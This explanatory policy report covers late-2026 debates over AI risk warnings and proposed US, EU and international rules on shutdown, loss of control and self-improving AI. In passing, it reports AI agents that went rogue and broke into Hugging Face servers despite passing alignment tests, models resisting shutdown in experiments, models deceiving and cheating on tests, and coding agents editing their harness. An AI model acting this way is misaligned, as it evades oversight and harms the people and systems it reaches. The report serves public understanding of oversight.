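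Delays are the most direct test of whether the warnings are marketing, because a company that delays loses time in a close race. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that over 100 staff moved to safety work. Amodei says the company has many times given up "revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

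Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, but rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after it, according to a Reuters report summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since other news also moves share prices. The announcement also came after the flotation, so it can't have raised the price at which Anthropic sold its shares.

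If Lifland's median estimate is right, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postponed dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, so the public gained little. The delay may well have been a real sacrifice, which would count against the claim that the warnings are only marketing, but its length is a poor guide to how much safer it made anyone.

The 14-day wait gains more time and may cost less, because Anthropic can still sell the new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests both versions of the wait in the AI Futures Project's model. Waiting 14 days each time delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and waiting 60 days delayed it by 126. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. These results don't independently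 confirm Lifland's, since both come from the AI Futures Project's model.

Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the inadequacy of 14 days "very nearly makes me speechless". He is a Swedish mathematician outside the companies who thinks the race should stop. He and Sacks both distrust what Anthropic offers, but Sacks thinks the company exaggerates the danger, while Häggström thinks it does far too little about it.

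### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the violations in detail.

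Korbak said OpenAI had told him it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The letter also said that how people communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

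If the researchers' account is right, both sides can cite the case. Those who think the warnings are marketing can cite it as a sign of what a company does when safety work becomes inconvenient, while those who think the danger is real can cite it as a sign that commercial pressure is weakening oversight and that some staff care enough to risk their jobs. If OpenAI's account is right, the case is about confidentiality and is little evidence of whether anyone believes the warnings. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared and which rules applied.

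The case shows why it is a mistake to ask whether "the industry" is sincere. An executive, a safety researcher and a shareholder in the same company may have different reasons for what they say about risk. Outside investigators also depend on employees to talk to them, so even a justified dismissal could make later findings less complete if it left colleagues afraid to speak.

### The interests of those who dismiss the danger

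People who play down the risk have interests too. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) says that Sacks has extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency and has steered policy to the industry's benefit. The group is a campaigning watchdog, but an investor in young AI companies would have something to lose from expensive regulation. Nvidia could sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), a view that also suits a government that wants to stay ahead of China.

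Saunders (2026) writes in *AIPolitics 29* that when Amodei proposed slowing down in September, Sacks told him to "go ahead" and said the companies should stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. This is a fair challenge to a company that says it is going too fast, but if that company slowed down alone, every other company would be free to continue.

Academic sceptics have less money at stake, but they also have interests to protect. The nonprofit that Kapoor and colleagues announced will need funding and attention. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a well-known thesis to defend, and scholars are usually reluctant to retract one.

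The warnings have also hurt AI leaders politically. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that the current generation of AI leaders is becoming "a monumental political liability" in Washington. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Congress had passed no new law in response. If the warnings were meant to win favourable rules, they were working badly, but that doesn't show whether they were sincere, since many sincere and cynical campaigns fail.

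### Where motive matters

Motive matters most when people have to take someone's word. Outsiders can't check the count of lines of code that Claude wrote, or read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, so it is reasonable to trust claims based on them less than a public measurement. It isn't always clear which way such claims might be biased, because a high estimate of how much AI speeds up research makes Anthropic's product look powerful, while a low one keeps the company below a threshold in its own safety policy.

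An argument can be judged without trusting the person who makes it. The growth equation gives the same result no matter who writes it down, so a critic has to show that one of its assumptions is false. An experiment that other people have repeated doesn't depend on trust in one group either. Palisade Research studies AI risk and Google sells AI models, but both found in shutdown experiments that clearer instructions greatly reduce resistance. Anyone with access to the models can repeat the tests.

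## How governments and legislators have responded

Most lawmakers can't assess the research behind either claim, so they have relied on incidents and on people they trust. The sponsors of the main American bills cite the break-ins of July 2026, warnings from people who build AI, or advice from safety groups. By early December they had proposed measures ranging from requests for company data to a permanent ban on superintelligence, but Congress had passed none of them. The executive branch had acted sooner, using export controls against one company's models. Other governments had mostly issued statements, though the European Union already had a code that covers loss of control.

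### The "kill switch" bill

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. News reports linked the bill to the break-in, but the draft is dated 13 July, so the disclosure probably drew attention to the bill rather than inspiring it.

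Lieu accepts at least the modest form of the shutdown claim. He said that powerful systems can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system they offer to others, if renting the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. The second threshold is a price, so the amount of computing needed to reach it rises as computing gets cheaper, unlike the fixed threshold in Anthropic's leaked draft.

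The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. Companies would also have 15 days to report any of four kinds of incident:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct the developer or operator did not intend that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage.
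- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though this request would not suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

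These duties fall on the company, not the model, so a company that can end every process on its own servers would meet the requirement even if its models ignored requests to stop. People stopped the agents in July in roughly this way, once they had noticed them. The bill would do less about copies running on computers that the company doesn't control.

The bill might also miss some of the events that made it newsworthy. All four of its incident definitions exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July break-ins began as tests. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that an attack on another company's servers no longer counts as red-teaming. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, but most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agency would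 have to update the definitions every year and could try to close both gaps then.

The fourth kind of incident, by contrast, could cover far too much. A coding agent that cheats on a test is pursuing a goal nobody intended. Even if this happened in only one session in ten thousand, a company with millions of sessions a day would have hundreds of incidents to report every day.

### Bills that would make companies disclose more

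Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the kill switch bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements: model cards (documents describing a model), risk management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. These requirements would depend on a developer's size. The bill would also replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced.

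A third bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, deals directly with AI systems doing AI research. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in the month after the Hugging Face break-in. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides says that Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies are automating research. He presents the bill as a response to the July statement by AI employees.

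The proposal would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, to track how well AI systems can develop their successors. Federal evaluators could request a company's internal figures, including estimates of how much work the company completes without human review, and would test each frontier model's ability to do AI research before release. A legislator could support this without believing that an intelligence explosion is likely, since the figures would also help show that one was not happening. The main weakness is that the power to request figures depends on testing agreements between the government and companies, so a company that signed no agreement might not have to disclose anything.

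### Jacob Coxon's resignation

These bills drew limited attention until 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity to speak out. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause human extinction within the next few years.

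Coxon also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. According to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff, and included members who seldom speak about AI policy. Dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, said he was working with Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks.

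The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements because AI might accelerate its own development. Most of the alarm in Congress, by contrast, was about extinction.

Coxon's post is good evidence of what some people inside Anthropic believe, especially since two colleagues who still worked there confirmed it. It contained no new measurement or experiment, so it added little evidence that they are right. It seems to have influenced legislators because insiders described the danger bluntly and gave a date for it.

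### Proposals to pause or ban

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They based their argument on AI executives' own admissions. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them build even more advanced products.

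A bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing the most advanced systems and get approval before releasing them to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Penalties could reach 20 years in prison.

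The ban extends to systems with "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Common Dreams reports that the list also includes the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but a court that read the list literally might find that it covers products already on sale, because models have deceived people in many published tests and ordinary coding agents can edit the software around them.

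Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of AI companies supported the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants a deal with China on AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

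Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has made the proposal that most specifically addresses self-improvement. His planned Human Control Over AI Act, which he described to CNBC on 28 September, would ban models that recursively improve themselves or independently alter their main goals, containment or shutdown controls (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The ban would stay in place until the government had set safeguards and a new agency had approved the activity.

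Under Khanna's proposed bill, the agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models. Independent auditors inside each frontier company would report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Khanna said he based the bill on talks with safety groups, including METR, MIRI and Palisade Research, and not on what AI executives had asked for. At the end of September, he had published only a summary of the bill and had not introduced it.

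### Doubts and delay in Congress

Not everyone in Congress found the warnings convincing. One senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The member still thought Congress needed to understand AI better. Moran, who had co-sponsored the kill switch bill, urged "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said AI needed to flourish.

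Timing and party leaders' priorities mattered at least as much as these doubts. When Coxon posted his warning, the House had only four days left in session before the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on data centres but gave no sign of pursuing broader AI regulation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. The next day, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) concluded that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the elections.

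Eleven AI bills cleared congressional committees over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

On 30 September, Hawley chaired a hearing of a Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, where Daniel Kokotajlo testified about automated research. Kokotajlo asked for less computing power to go into AI R&D and for far more transparency. He said that several groups of agents had gone rogue at OpenAI, but that the company had let METR investigate only one. He compared this to letting inspectors visit Jurassic Park after a death but not letting them ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

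He also told the senators that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had apparently received some alignment training and had scores that looked reasonable on alignment tests. If so, they could have passed the checks under a law that relied mainly on testing models before release. That strengthens the case for these bills' provisions on continuous monitoring, incident reports and inspectors inside companies.

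Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. The anonymous sceptic supported the idea because a select committee could build up expertise that members of ordinary committees don't have time to acquire. Some members objected that it would intrude on existing committees. As of September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create one if his party won a majority. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, later argued in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that the threat from automated AI research was urgent enough to justify a joint committee of both chambers.

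### The White House

The executive branch intervened before Congress did. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice.

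The kill switch bill would give the government "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, as Lieu put it in a quote published by Roll Call, with deadlines and a right of appeal. Export controls are an awkward substitute because they are meant to restrict who may receive a technology. The voluntary framework provides access 30 days before release, but a company may use a new model for research for months before planning to release it, so the model could already have helped to build its successor by then.

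President Trump's public position changed over the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. The next day Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described his opposition to regulation as an obstacle to agreement in Congress. At the United Nations a week later, he attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

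In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

Trump no longer dismissed the danger entirely, but he had accepted no binding rule on American companies. In his remark about winning, he also assumed that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive. Chan and colleagues fear that such a lead would be decisive, which is partly why they want limits, while Trump sees it as a reason to go faster.

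### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a September summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Chan and colleagues recommend sharing information about incidents to reduce the risk of conflict during an intelligence explosion. They also want countries to agree on which early signs of an intelligence explosion to report, but the announcement included no such agreement.

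Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

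Keeping a person involved in a decision to fire a weapon is different from being able to correct or switch off an AI system, and it would not slow automated research. In September, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, had asked for something more concrete, an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

### Leaders of other countries

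On 21 September a group of mostly European leaders published a joint statement. The version on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France are not listed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, and the statement remained open to others.

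The signatories say that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Their evidence is that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that leading scientists and executives warn of development moving too fast to manage. They call for three things:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
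- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise.
- UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

The statement accepts the concern about control more clearly than the claim about acceleration, and it does not mention self-improvement. A week earlier, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, and Brakel repeated that demand in his response to the leaders. He welcomed the idea of an international institution but warned governments against protecting the companies from legal liability.

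### Europe's code and Britain's testing institute

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess and reduce. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act.

Uuk and colleagues found that developers who have to assess this risk have only weak published evidence to draw on. They advise regulators with limited resources not to neglect risks that have stronger evidence. Because a model may have memorised answers to questions about itself, they prefer tests of how models behave to tests that ask such questions. They also recommend that regulators collect incident reports, but warn that the worst incidents may be impossible to detect or reverse.

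Britain's main contribution has been AISI, its testing institute. AISI tests models but does not license them. It can find dangerous behaviour and publish its findings, as it did after its own incident in July. Other governments could use its results as evidence when deciding on their own rules.

### What existing law requires companies to report

Chan and colleagues cite the EU code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples of rules that don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research, or don't specify what to report.

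California's law partly covers internal use. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk from using their own models internally, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of that risk. But a developer can describe the risk as low without disclosing how much of its research AI systems do or how fast that share is rising. New York's law requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but research might accelerate rapidly in an orderly way without ever producing such an incident.

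The uniform national standards in the FRONTIER Act could replace parts of these state laws. The effect on oversight of internal research would depend on whether the federal rules for it were stronger or weaker than the state rules.

The table compares what the main measures would do about each claim:

| Measure | Automated AI research | Shutdown and loss of control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing specific | Companies must be able to shut systems down, and the government can order it | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
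| FRONTIER Act | Audits and risk assessments | Incident reports | Introduced 23 July 2026 and sent to committee |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Federal requests for internal figures, tests of research ability | Nothing specific | Introduced in summer 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause on advanced AI until rules exist | Ban on systems able to subvert shutdown commands | Unveiled 23 September 2026 |
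| Human Control Over AI Act | Ban on self-improving models until an agency approves, licences for training | Standards for kill switches, penalties for disabling them | Planned as of late September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal use | Published plans for managing catastrophic risk | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | No adequate reporting of internal research use | Developers assess and reduce loss of control | Published July 2025 |
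| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Nothing specific | Testing, incident sharing, a possible international institution | Non-binding statement |

### How to define self-improvement in law

Lawmakers who want to limit AI self-improvement first have to define it. Under Ord's broad definition, a company practises recursive self-improvement whenever it uses one model to help build the next. A ban using this definition would cover nearly every leading developer and much ordinary programming.

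A narrower law could ban only research with no human involvement. Khanna's summary comes close to this by covering models that change their objectives or controls "on their own". A company might escape such a ban by having an employee approve each change without understanding it. A reporting rule limited to fully autonomous work would have a similar problem. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, but none of the work ran entirely without people, so Anthropic would have reported zero under such a rule.

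The Sanders and Casar bill refers to a system's ability to modify its own functions. This would cover an agent that rewrites a small part of its own harness, but it could miss the much more important case of a model that designs and trains a separate, more capable successor, because that model hasn't modified itself.

A bill from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies may devote to recursive self-improvement. It would also require monthly safety reports with independent verification. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) covered the bill on 7 December. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced the same day, which includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency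 shutdown plans.

An auditor can check how a company uses its chips more easily than whether its employees understand what they approve. But someone still has to decide which computing counts toward the cap, since the same experiment might make a model both cheaper for customers and better at research. Because the cap limits only a share of the company's computing, the total allowed would grow as the company buys more chips, and more efficient software would let it do more research within the cap.

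Shutdown duties are easier to define because a company can show in a drill that it can turn a system off. The Kill Switch Act's first kind of incident, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, is also defined by behaviour, so no one has to prove a motive. The third kind is harder to apply because it includes hiding an "intention", and researchers have no reliable way to establish what a model intends.

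Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has proposed a definition that would be even harder to apply. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered in June, would cover AI that might cause a widespread loss of human control or might have "indicator properties of self awareness". In *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a page about another of his bills, he worries that AI could become a "creature" with its own objectives. He cites research on models that deceive, cheat and even plot murder, but says that virtually nobody is studying how to prevent self-awareness and ambition in AI. A system could resist shutdown without being self-aware, so testing for self-awareness would be a poor way to decide which systems need an off switch.

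Any definition may also go out of date quickly. The Kill Switch Act would have regulators revise their definition every year, and California's emergency services office would adjust the proposed caps every quarter. If automated research compressed years of progress into months, even quarterly revisions might come too late, so the rules would need limits that took effect automatically when a company's measurements passed a set level.
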